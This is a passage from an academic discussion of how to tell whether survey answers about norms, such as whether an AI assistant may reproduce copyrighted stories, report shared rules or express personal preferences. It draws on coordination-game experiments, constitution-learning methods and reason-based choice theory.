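A change of taste would distinguish Paul's wish from Ines's principle, though news that readers accept copying doesn't. If Paul read a few of the original stories he wanted assistants to write and found them dull, he would lose his reason for saying "no". Ines could find them just as dull and still object to copying without consent.

This suggests a counterfactual test of what would have to change for a respondent to answer differently. A preference report should change with the respondent's own tastes and with what she stands to gain or lose. A norm report should stay the same when those change, but should change when the shared rule changes or when the situation changes so that the rule applies differently.

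For someone who answered "no, it may not" to question B, the test makes these predictions.

| What changes | If the "no" expressed a wish | If the "no" reported a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| She tires of the assistant's original stories | Could switch | Stays |
| She will earn $100 if assistants reproduce stories | Could switch | Stays |
| Her community adopts a rule that permits copying | Stays | Switches |
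| The copyright on the stories expires | Could switch | Switches |

The last row is weak evidence either way, because someone who wanted assistants to refuse for the authors' sake might stop minding once the authors had been dead for decades. Most of the evidence comes from the first three rows. Ines's answer stays the same in all three, which distinguishes her from Paul, whose answer changes with his tastes, and from a rule-reporter, whose answer changes with the rule.

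Researchers can change what people stand to gain, though they can't easily change what people like. Economists who study norms have changed these incentives by paying people for accurate answers and by giving them different roles in a game.

### Paying people to agree with one another

Krupka and Weber published the best-known method for measuring social norms in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They define a social norm as a collective judgement that scores every available action from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). To measure it, they ask people to rate actions and pay them for giving the same rating as everybody else.

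Each rater reads about a person who must choose among several actions, and rates every action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". There is no neutral option, because raters who wanted to match could all have chosen it. At the end, the experimenters draw one action at random. If a rater's rating of that action is the most common one in her session, she earns a bonus, which was $5 in Pittsburgh and $10 in Michigan.

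Suppose Rosa, an invented rater, reads about someone who has $10 and gives $2 to a stranger. Rosa herself thinks this is "somewhat appropriate", but she expects the other raters to be harsher. This table shows how likely she thinks each rating is to be the most common, and what she can expect to earn by choosing it if the bonus is $5.

| Rating | Chance that it is the most common | Expected bonus |
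|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 25% | $1.25 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 65% | $3.25 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 8% | $0.40 |
| Very appropriate | 2% | $0.10 |

Rosa ticks "somewhat inappropriate". Giving her own opinion would cost her $2.85 on average. If she came to admire small gifts even more, none of these figures would change unless she also changed her mind about the other raters.

Her tick is literally a choice, since she makes it for money. It also reveals that she prefers having $5 to not having it, but the experimenters already knew that. Because they know what she wants, they can infer from her tick what she believes about a shared judgement. An analyst who took the tick as evidence that she dislikes small gifts would have picked the wrong grounding.

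Krupka and Weber do use preferences to explain how people act on norms. They suppose that a person who takes action *a* gets the utility

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma\, N(a)$$

Here *π(a)* is the money the action brings her, and *V* is the value she puts on that money. *N(a)* is the action's score under the norm, and *γ* (gamma) is how much she cares about complying. Someone whose *γ* is zero always chooses the action that brings her the most money, but she can still report *N* as accurately as anybody else.

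In this formula, only *V* and *γ* describe the person. The scores in *N* describe her group, and Krupka and Weber measure them by asking people who never make the choice in question. It would be surprising that strangers could supply *N* if it were only another of her preferences. So although the formula puts norms inside a utility function, it supports the measurement objection less than a defender might think.

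### Giving and taking

Krupka and Weber applied the method to two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing, and the dictator may give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5, and the dictator may give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final splits. For example, to finish with $8, the dictator gives $2 in the standard version and takes $3 in the bully version.

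Of the 199 raters, 107 rated the standard game and 92 rated the bully game, and nobody had rated the other game first. The table shows the average ratings for actions that leave the dictator with at least half the money.

| Dictator ends with | Standard version | Average rating | Bully version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Gives $0 | −0.80 | Takes $5 | −0.90 |
| $9 | Gives $1 | −0.64 | Takes $4 | −0.83 |
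| $8 | Gives $2 | −0.44 | Takes $3 | −0.67 |
| $7 | Gives $3 | −0.16 | Takes $2 | −0.38 |
| $6 | Gives $4 | 0.14 | Takes $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 | Gives $5 | 0.87 | Takes nothing | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking more harshly than giving when both left the dictator with the same amount. The difference was clear for the four outcomes in which the dictator ended with $6 to $9, but only marginally significant when the dictator ended with everything, perhaps because there was little room for a lower rating. Most raters thought it somewhat appropriate to end with $6 by giving $4, but the most common rating for ending with $6 by taking $1 was "somewhat inappropriate".

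The ratings shifted even more when the dictator could leave the game. Playing and keeping all $10 scored −0.80, while taking $10 and leaving, so that the other person never learned there had been a game, scored −0.07. The ratings changed with the situation even though the payoffs were identical.

This confirms only one part of the test. Wishes could change in the same way, since someone who dislikes grabbing might want dictators not to do it. The dictators' own choices also changed when Krupka and Weber had 106 other students play one version or the other for real money. Leaving aside the nine who gave away more than half, 17% of standard dictators split the money equally, compared with 37% of those in the bully version. The ratings predict this change, because a bully who wants to avoid a bad rating has fewer options short of an equal split.

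Comparing the ratings with what dictators did is more useful. In the standard game, 82% of raters called keeping everything "very inappropriate", and 83% called an equal split "very appropriate". Of the 52 dictators in that game, 16 kept everything and only 8 split equally. So the ratings are a poor guide to what dictators wanted to do with their own $10. They might still reflect what the raters wanted *other people* to do, since the raters had nothing at stake in the game.

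### The replication

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison with 751 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. About 150 of them did the original task with a bonus for matching. For the five outcomes that favour the dictator, they rated taking an average of 0.22 lower than giving on the scale from −1 to 1. The average difference in the 2013 figures is 0.19, so the original result held up well outside the universities.

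The other participants answered in four different ways. Some did the matching task without a bonus, which made no significant difference. Others said whether they believed each action was socially appropriate, without trying to match anyone. Their answers showed a gap between giving and taking of about 0.43, nearly twice the gap in the matching task. Huffman and colleagues suspect that matching narrows the gap because each participant is guessing what others will guess, and someone who is unsure may fall back on the final payoffs, which are the same in both versions.

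Some participants also misunderstood the task. Before starting, they had to identify how they were supposed to answer. About half of those in the matching task got this wrong at first, compared with fewer than 10% of those who gave their views directly. One of the wrong options was to report one's own beliefs about what is appropriate, so many people presumably first thought the experimenters wanted their opinion. Participants couldn't continue until they had chosen correctly, and the average ratings came out close to the originals. Krupka and Weber had no such check, so some of their raters may have been giving their own opinions.

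The result is mostly encouraging for developers, because paying annotators to match one another is expensive and confusing, and here a simple unpaid question detected the same norm. It also predicted the 2013 dictators' behaviour slightly better. But almost everyone agrees that grabbing a stranger's money is worse than failing to share one's own, so personal opinion and the shared rule coincide in this case. Huffman and colleagues warn that direct questions may pick up personal opinion where norms are controversial, and the rules about AI and copyright surely are.

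### Dictators, recipients and bystanders

If ratings express wishes, they should depend on who stands to gain. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) tested this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* with 114 students in Maastricht. A random draw made 38 students dictators with €10 and 38 recipients with nothing. After the dictators had divided the money and the recipients had learned the result, both groups rated all eleven actions. The other 38 students were bystanders, who rated the actions without having played. The experimenters paired each rater with someone in the same role and paid both €10 if their ratings of a randomly drawn action matched.

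The three groups gave very similar ratings.

| Action | Bystanders | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Gives €1 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| Gives €5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gives everything | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Erkut and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups for any action. Dictators and recipients differed most over giving everything away, which recipients rated higher, as one would expect if their wishes affected their ratings. But recipients were also more lenient than dictators about a gift of €1, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. These differences look much more like noise than like each group favoring its own interests.

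The experiment could have missed a modest bias, however. A rough calculation suggests that, with 38 people in each group and ratings this varied, it had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of about 0.3 points for a gift of €2 and nearly 0.6 for giving everything away. It might well have missed an effect of being a dictator as large as the effect of turning "giving" into "taking", which was about 0.2 points.

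The experiment also collected the players' ratings after the money had been divided, so a lenient rating could excuse a selfish dictator but couldn't earn her any more money from the game. It doesn't cover a respondent who still has a stake in her answer because she expects it to shape an assistant she will use for years.

The bonus also matters, because a selfish dictator who rated her own conduct "very appropriate" would probably have failed to match and missed the €10 bonus. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people for their personal judgements of fairness before and after playing similar games. Players who had acted less fairly than they had said was right tended to adjust their later judgements to fit their behaviour. The results may differ because people bend their own standards more readily than their estimates of everyone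 else's, or because the personal judgements earned no bonus. Most annotators get no bonus for describing a norm accurately, so developers can't assume that their answers will be as steady as those in Maastricht.

### The same people, matching different groups

Erkut and colleagues varied the stakes and kept the norm fixed. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, did the reverse by asking the same people about the norms of different groups. They analysed the answers of 155 students at a business school in the north-eastern United States, 46 of them born abroad. Each student rated how appropriate seven possible tips on a $10 lunch were. In one round the goal was to match the ratings of another student at the university, and in another to match those of a participant born in the same country. In a final round, students gave their personal view.

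Students from countries with lower tipping norms than America's changed their answers in the expected direction. The tip they rated most appropriate was about 3 percentage points higher when matching fellow students than when matching compatriots. Only the group they were matching changed from one page to the next; their desire to keep their money and their sympathy for waiters can hardly have changed.

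On average, the students born abroad personally favoured a tip of 15.6% but thought that the university favoured 16.6%. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it is in the direction one would expect from lower tipping norms at home. For students born in the United States, the two figures were almost the same.

The results for punctuality were weaker. Students also rated how appropriate it is to arrive early or late for a meeting at the library. Ratings by students from countries with a relaxed attitude to lateness didn't differ significantly between the two rounds, but there were only 20 of these students. The experimenters always asked for personal views last, so students may have chosen those answers partly to agree or contrast with what they had just written.

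This experiment comes closest to the counterfactual test, and it makes it very hard to maintain that every answer about a norm expresses a wish about the conduct. It still leaves a gap, because the personal question was about what the student thought *appropriate*, which is a moral or social opinion and not a liking. Nobody asked these students what they would like to pay, which for many of them would presumably have been nothing.

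### Is it there, and is it allowed?

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), a machine learning study, also offers evidence on how norm reports compare with factual reports. The researchers wrote four simple codes of conduct, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and had 20 online workers judge each item in each of two ways.

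One group of workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a worker found at least one, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the code. The other group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should agree, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has a banned feature.

In all four settings, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation was higher for the factual questions, by somewhat under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first set of workers what the judgements were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

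Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on labels from the factual questions and others on direct verdicts, then tested how well both predicted direct verdicts about new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from replacing 20% to 40% of the training labels with noise. A school that used such a model to check lunches would reject some meals that people who knew the rule would have allowed.

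These results separate factual questions from normative ones, but not normative questions from questions about preferences, because nobody asked the workers whether they would like the meal or want the dog next door. The difference could even support the measurement objection. Something other than the perceived facts made the workers more lenient when they applied a rule, and it might have been a preference. For example, people who like dogs may hesitate to say that a dog breaks the rules.

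Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Workers seem to have given unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, possibly because wrongly finding a violation could harm somebody, whereas wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it. On this view, the workers apply a stricter standard of proof to verdicts, as jurors do. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the counterfactual test could. If the leniency comes from fondness for dogs, people who dislike dogs should show less of it. If it comes from caution about harm, it should grow when the penalty is eviction instead of a warning, whatever the worker thinks of dogs.

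### Matching on the wrong thing

Krupka and Weber's method pays raters a bonus for agreeing with each other, whether or not their ratings are accurate. If all the raters in a session ticked "very appropriate" for every action because it was in the last column, they would all earn the bonus, and the experimenters would record a norm that permits everything. The method works only if the shared norm is the most obvious thing for raters to agree on.

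Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tried to mislead raters. They put a row of four faces, from a red frown to a green smile, beside the four possible ratings, and in one version made the green smile bigger than the rest. In a trial run where people only had to pick the same face as most others, 88% chose the big green smile. Picking that face was therefore a very good way to earn the bonus without thinking about norms.

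In the main experiment, with 773 people, the faces made no difference to ratings of dictators who gave half or less, evidently because raters found it easier to agree on the norm than on the smile. The faces did have a small effect on ratings of dictators who gave more than half. Some people call such generosity very appropriate and others find it excessive, so raters had no clear norm to agree on, and more of them relied on the smile.

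The objection has some force for the questions that AI developers most need to ask. If people have no shared view about whether an assistant may imitate a living author's style, a bonus for matching other people's answers won't create one. It may instead lead them to agree on whichever answer sounds most cautious. A developer can check for this by reversing the order of the answers, or by asking different people what they think without a bonus and comparing the results.

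Matching also misses principles that the majority doesn't share. If Ines expected most raters to approve of copying, she would earn more by ticking "appropriate", and her answer would not record her objection about consent. A developer has to ask about such principles separately.

### Preferences that ignore one's own stake

Even if a larger experiment confirmed that dictators, recipients and bystanders all give the same ratings, a defender of the measurement objection could still say that the ratings express an *impartial* preference. Many people want money to go where it is fairest, even when they would lose by it. That would still be a preference, even though it wouldn't change with a person's own stakes.

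This is a good reply, and the experiment in Maastricht doesn't rebut it. But someone with an impartial preference for the fairest outcome should change her answer only when the outcome for the people involved changes, not when an experimenter tells her to match a different group. The foreign students who moved their ratings by 3 percentage points when the group they were told to match changed weren't revising their view of what waiters deserve.

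The defender can answer that the participants were playing a guessing game about Americans for money, so of course their answers were about Americans. This leaves open whether people who answer an ordinary survey, with no bonus and no group to match, are also reporting a rule or are saying what they impartially want. Huffman and colleagues found that removing the bonus changed little, but their unpaid matching task still told people to guess the most common rating. The defender's reading therefore remains possible for a plain question such as "May an assistant reproduce copyrighted stories?"

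### An experiment that would separate the readings

Imagine that researchers set up a large number of online reading clubs, each with its own story assistant. They vary three things at random:

- **The respondent's stake.** Some members get a $10 voucher if their club's assistant reproduces a copyrighted story, and others get nothing.
- **The club's rule.** Some clubs start with a rule that permits reproducing stories, some with a rule that forbids it, and some with no rule.
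- **The effect on authors.** In some clubs the researchers pay the authors for every copy, and in others the authors receive nothing.

Members then see examples of what the assistant might write. The researchers ask some members a factual question ("Does this reproduce a passage from the story?"), some a normative one ("May the assistant write this?") and some a question about preferences ("On balance, would you rather it wrote this?"). Different members get different questions so that no one can adjust one answer to fit another. The answers to "May the assistant write this?" should follow one of these patterns.

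| What the answer expresses | Voucher | Rule | Payment to authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own advantage | Moves it | No effect | No effect |
| An impartial preference | No effect | No effect | Moves it |
| A report of the club's rule | No effect | Moves it | No effect |
| A wish that assistants obey the rule | No effect | Moves it | No effect |

The last two rows are the same, so these changes can't distinguish a report from a conformist's wish. To tell them apart, the researchers could also ask members of the clubs that forbid copying whether they would be glad or sorry to learn that a fault had made the assistant reproduce the story anyway. Someone who wants the rule obeyed would be sorry. Dana would say that the assistant may not reproduce the story, but she would be glad that it had. Letting members decide what the assistant does would be a worse test, because Dana might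 feel bound by the rule if the decision were hers, as Marta did in the jury room.

The groups would have to be much larger than those in Maastricht. If 80% of members without a voucher said "no, it may not", the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of noticing that the voucher had lowered this to 70%.

Real answers would probably be mixed. Suppose the voucher moved answers about preferences by 30 points and answers about what the assistant may do by 3, while the rule moved answers about what the assistant may do by 50. The researchers could conclude that self-interest affects norm reports only about a tenth as strongly as it affects stated preferences, and treat that effect as a bias to correct. If the voucher moved both kinds of answer by 30 points, the defender would be right about these respondents, whatever they thought they were doing.

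A written rule makes the test rather easy, because members need only remember what they have read. Clubs without a rule are more revealing because their members have no rule to report. If they still answer the normative question, they must be drawing on something else, such as the customs of other clubs, the law, a principle like Ines's, or what they want. If their answers change with the voucher or the payment to authors while answers in the other clubs stay fixed, then members are using the same words to report a rule where one exists and to do something closer to voting where none does.

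## Whether norm answers depend on reasons

Researchers could ask members of a club with no rule about reproducing stories why they say its assistant may not reproduce one. One member might answer that the story's author never agreed to it, and another that she just doesn't like it. If the author did agree, the first member ought to take his answer back, but the second need not, because she never claimed that anything supported her dislike.

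This suggests a defeated-reason test, in which the developer finds the reason behind an answer, shows the respondent that it is false or doesn't apply, and asks again. The answer should change if it is about a norm, but not if it expresses a bare taste.

### When the author consents

Seven of the ten respondents said "no" to question B. The table shows how four of them might respond if the developer told them that the author had agreed in writing to let assistants reproduce the stories. One of the four is Leah, another invented respondent.

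| Respondent | Reason for saying "no" | Answer to B after the news | What they would rather the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Copyright law forbids it | Switches to "yes" | Reproduce the stories, as before |
| Ines | Copying without consent is wrong | Switches to "yes" | Might not mind any more |
| Leah | She feels sorry for the author | Switches to "yes" | Doesn't mind any more |
| Paul | He wants original stories | Still "no" | Write something original, as before |

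The test works well for Dana. Her answer changed while her wish stayed the same, so her answer can't have rested on her wish. But the test doesn't distinguish Ines from Leah. Leah was expressing a wish, but she had a reason for it and gave it up when the reason disappeared.

More precise news would distinguish Ines from Leah. If the author signed the agreement but now regrets it, Ines should say "yes" because the author consented, and Leah should say "no" because the author is unhappy. If nobody asked the author, but the author would have been delighted, Ines should say "no" and Leah should say "yes". Learning which reason an answer depends on therefore tells the developer more than learning only whether it depends on a reason.

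Factual reports depend on reasons too. The hospital technician would withdraw her "−12 °C" if she learned that the thermometer was broken, much as Dana would withdraw her "no" if she learned that she had misread the law. Norm reports resemble temperature readings in this respect, but Leah's case shows that some wishes also depend on reasons.

### Preferences have reasons as well

Most preferences are more like Leah's than like a bare taste. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) give the example of someone who craves coffee and goes to a café partly because it serves coffee. If she learns that the coffee machine has broken down, she will presumably go somewhere else, because she still craves coffee but no longer prefers that café.

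Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values. These reasons involve evaluative concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or beauty, which both describe and judge something. Applying such a concept can take a lot of work. To decide whether an action was helpful, for instance, a person has to work out what somebody was trying to do and then judge whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

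They propose modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately by each concept that matters to her.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs those judgements together, as far as she can, to get an overall ranking.
3. **Decide.** She acts on the ranking.

Dana might judge that reproducing the stories is good for readers, slightly bad for authors and against the current rules. Weighing all this, she ranks reproducing above refusing. If the decision were hers and she felt free to follow that ranking, the assistant would reproduce the stories.

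Dana takes question B to be only about her judgement of the rules. That judgement belongs to the first stage, so she can answer before weighing anything. Her all-things-considered preference comes out of the second stage, and an answer about one doesn't settle the other. Separating norms from preferences this way is more useful than saying that only norms have reasons.

The second stage may also fail to produce a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better overall, even though she can easily say which country is freer. Similarly, a respondent could be sure that a rule forbids copying but have no settled view about whether she wants assistants to copy.

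In principle, an AI system could infer from people's decisions which concepts they used, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that decisions alone may carry too little information. They suggest getting some of the missing knowledge from large language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful".

### What a ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues make a related argument about the format of preference data. A preference ordering ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C* without recording why. It can't easily represent that somebody values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health so she can be there for her children.

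They think this matters most when groups disagree. One group might defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. The two groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds, but a developer who sees only their rankings sees opposite tastes. Similarly, from rankings alone, a society's rejection of slavery would look like an arbitrary change of preference.

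The argument is sound as a criticism of rankings, but it also applies to answers about norms that come without reasons. Dana, Ines, Leah and Paul all told the developer "no". If the developer stores only that word, the norm data contain no more reasons than preference data do. Edelman and colleagues concede that a ranking could include reasons if its options described the world in enough detail, though the number of options would then be impractically large.

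Researchers have tried to recover the missing reasons from comparisons alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with a set of pairwise choices and looks for a short "constitution", a list of written principles, that would lead a language model to make the same choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the data and discards the weak ones. The aim is to find

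$$\hat{c} = \underset{c:\,|c| \le n}{\arg\max}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)$$

Here *c* is a constitution of at most *n* principles, *p_o* is the set of original choices, and *p_M(c)* is the set of choices language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of choices on which the two sets match.

High agreement shows that the principles predict the choices, which can expose unnoticed biases in a dataset. It doesn't show that the annotators had those principles in mind. Suppose annotators picked the longer of two answers in 70 out of 100 comparisons, and the longer answer was always the politer one too. "Choose the longer answer" and "choose the politer answer" would each match 70% of the choices.

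### Using the reasons that annotators give

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) includes a real comparison with this problem. A user had typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologised for not speaking the language and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other, which was longer, said that it didn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asked what they meant. The annotator preferred the longer response, and her written explanation was about tone: she found the request to rephrase "in English" dismissive. Without that explanation, a reader might have guessed that she wanted more detail.

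Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore uses the explanations. A language model turns each one into general principles, and the method groups and summarises similar principles. It then scores each principle by how often it predicts annotators' choices in relevant comparisons. This scoring partly checks the explanations, because a principle an annotator made up on the spot will probably predict other choices badly.

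Half of the final principles come from a second source, a survey in which people described in their own words how AI systems should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added these because some concerns rarely come up in ordinary comparisons. For example, annotators have few chances to object to vile statements if the model almost never makes them.

They built one constitution of ten principles this way and another with their own version of Inverse Constitutional AI, then showed both to 51 people.

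| Question | Preferred the grounded constitution | Preferred the inverse constitution | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the United States? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is more morally grounded? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |

The experiment doesn't show how much of this result is due to reasons, because only the grounded constitution contained principles from the survey. Participants' comments suggest that those principles mattered a great deal. All 70 comments in favour of safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution, and these topics were far more common in the survey than in the annotators' explanations. Fairness, for example, came up in 11.5% of the survey answers and 0.7% of the explanations.

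Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without seeing the whole constitutions. They didn't significantly prefer either method's principles. The clearest difference was in fairness, where the inverse principles scored slightly higher (4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08). Researchers would have to leave out the survey and build two constitutions from the same comparisons, one with the explanations and one without, to find out what the reasons contributed.

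The first two rows of the table also bear on the measurement objection. Participants answered separately for themselves and for the country, and the totals were almost identical. As with taking and giving in the dictator game, when personal and public standards agree on a question, the answers can't show which standard people were using.

### Asking what a rule is for

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected reasons by having a language model, GPT-4, interview 500 Americans, who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider when replying.

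Many people began with a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer could then ask what they paid attention to when deciding that the rule was right, what good thing it was meant to protect, and when they had lived by it. From the answers it wrote a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to in such a choice. The card was supposed to leave out anything that was only a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, it might include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

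Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In the sense the stories were written to convey, one value is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first makes clear what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

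This resembles the defeated-reason test, since participants judged whether someone should give up one basis for choosing after seeing a better one. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same proportion thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even though other participants had judged some values wiser.

The graph can also pick out reasons that few people start with. Among women who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of a ranking in which a value gains by beating values that have themselves beaten many others, but it fell slightly in a simple vote count.

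The weak point is the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A stricter version would show other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If a majority of each group approved of the move they read about, they would have been judging the story rather than the move.

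Klingefjord and colleagues also distinguish what they call values from both norms and preferences, so a card doesn't report a shared rule. One of their suggestions for training a model on the graph is to rank responses by the values behind them, which would turn the graph back into ordinary preference data. The training data would no longer include the reasons, but anyone could still look them up in the graph to see why one response ranked above another.

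### Reasons inside choice theory

A defender of the measurement objection may answer that a theory of preference can include reasons, as Dietrich and List's does. In standard theory, a person's ranking of fully described outcomes is fixed, and her choices change only when she gets new information about how to reach them. In Dietrich and List's theory, the ranking itself can change with her "motivating reasons", the considerations that affect it at the time.

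In one of their examples, a voter could care about two things in health care, whether it is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for her. In the simplest version of the theory, each reason has a weight, here 2 for availability and 1 for cheapness. If both reasons motivate her, she prefers expensive care for everyone, which scores 2, to cheap care that others can't get, which scores 1. If only cost motivates her, the options score 0 and 1, and she prefers the second, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

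The general version needs no numbers. It ranks combinations of reasons directly:

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } x\} \;\geq\; \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } y\}$$

*M* is the set of reasons that motivate the person, and *R* is any reason in it. The left-hand side means she likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* when those reasons motivate her. The sign ≥ on the right means she ranks the first combination of reasons at least as high as the second.

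Dietrich and List prove that such a ranking of combinations exists exactly when a person meets two conditions. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same motivating reasons. Second, her preference between two options stays the same if a new reason starts to motivate her but is true of neither. For example, starting to care about Bordeaux shouldn't affect her choice between two dinners without wine.

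Dietrich and List also discuss an apparent counterexample to the second condition. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then he starts to care about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, and his preference reverses, although neither place serves wine. They reply that another reason, such as sophisticated food, must have started to matter to him too. That is plausible, but an analyst could defend the condition against any counterexample by adding reasons afterwards, just as they could by re-describing the options.

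The theory can include norms. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, by Dietrich and List (2016), the features that motivate a person can include whether an option conforms to a social norm in that setting. This easily covers Sen's guest, who leaves the last apple. A defender could then say that question B makes Dana think only about the current rule, and that she prefers refusal when that is her only reason.

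This keeps the word "preference" but misdescribes Dana. In the theory, a motivating reason affects what a person actually prefers, but Dana knows about the rule throughout and would still be glad if the assistant reproduced the stories. Dietrich and List's reinterpretation of their formula describes her better. The ranking can represent the preferences a person *ought* to have, given the reasons that really count, rather than her actual preferences. The same mathematics then describes Dana's judgement about what an assistant ought to do, so her answer's fit with the mathematics can't show that it is a want.

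The theory also needs more evidence than choices provide. If Dana wrote "refuse", the rule may have been her only reason, it may have outweighed her enjoyment, or she may have disliked the stories. Her answer fits all three explanations, so to decide among them an analyst has to ask about her reasons or change them. The defender can therefore describe norm answers as preferences based on reasons, but must give up the idea that choices alone reveal those preferences.

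The theory does answer part of Edelman and colleagues' complaint about disagreement. If two groups rank free speech differently, the theory can represent whether they are motivated by different reasons or weigh the same reasons differently.

### Reasons invented afterwards

People can also give reasons that had nothing to do with their answer. Dietrich and List mention people who pretend they made a choice for respectable reasons when their actual motives were different. People can do something similar without realising it.

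In experiments on choice blindness, psychologists ask people to choose between options, secretly swap their choice for a different one, and then ask them to explain it. People often miss the swap and explain the new choice as if it were their own.

The reasons people give for a swapped choice can't have produced their original one. This is a serious problem for any method that collects explanations after people have chosen. An annotator who says that a response was "dismissive" may be reporting what led to her choice, or she may be working out afterward what could have justified it.

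But these experiments don't show that people usually invent their reasons, because the participants were explaining answers they hadn't given, whereas annotators normally explain their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reason can justify an action without having caused it, which may be enough for a developer who wants a system to act on justifiable grounds. Even so, someone who would argue equally well for either answer gives the developer little evidence about which is right.

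### Rules that people follow without a reason

Some people would struggle to give any reason for a rule. Someone who says that forks go on the left may not know why. The participants who waited at the red light in Gächter and colleagues' experiment obeyed a rule that protected nobody. A rule that once had a reason can also become a habit, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for people who act on past judgements without making them again.

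These cases are less troubling than they seem for the claim that norm answers rest on reasons, because someone can have a reason to believe a rule exists without having a reason for the rule itself. The person laying the table has no reason for the rule that forks go on the left, but she believes it exists because she has seen hundreds of tables. If she learned that her family was unusual and most people put forks on the right, she would probably stop saying that forks go on the left.

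Dana thinks the reasons for today's copyright terms are bad, but persuading her that they are even worse wouldn't change her report of the law, because a law can be in force even if the reasons for it are bad. A developer who argued against the rule's purpose and saw no change in her answer might wrongly conclude that she was expressing a taste. Ines's answer does depend on the rule's purpose, because she is stating a principle of her own.

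People also give reasons for their tastes. Paul might say that copied stories are boring, which is a good reason for him not to want them but has no force for a reader who loves them. Ines's reason, that the author hasn't agreed, applies whether or not a reader would enjoy the story, and anyone can check it. The developer can therefore also ask respondents, "Would your reason still count for someone who would love the story?" A "yes" would be better evidence of a norm than merely having a reason, though someone who universalises their own tastes could say "yes" too.

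### Asking for a reason and removing one

The best design would both ask people for their reasons and remove reasons to see whether their answers change. Asking takes little work and can turn up reasons the developer would never have thought of. Removing a reason takes more work, but it doesn't depend on people knowing why they answered as they did.

Suppose researchers ask a large group question B and have everyone who says "no" explain why. A week later, they tell a random half of these people that the author has consented. They tell the rest something irrelevant, such as that the author has moved to Lisbon. Then they ask the question again. They wait a week because someone who has just written "the author hasn't agreed" may feel obliged to switch to be consistent. The invented figures below show the share who switch to "yes".

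| Reason given a week earlier | Told that the author consented | Told that the author moved |
|---|---|---|
| The author hasn't agreed | 60% | 10% |
| Any other reason | 20% | 10% |

Learning about consent shifted the first group's answers by 50 percentage points and the second group's by only 10, so people's stated reasons were a good guide to what their answers depended on. If both groups had shifted by 30 points, consent would still have mattered, but the stated reasons wouldn't have shown whose answers depended on it. Researchers would also need to ask some participants what they would rather the assistant did, because Leah's answer and her preference change for the same reason.

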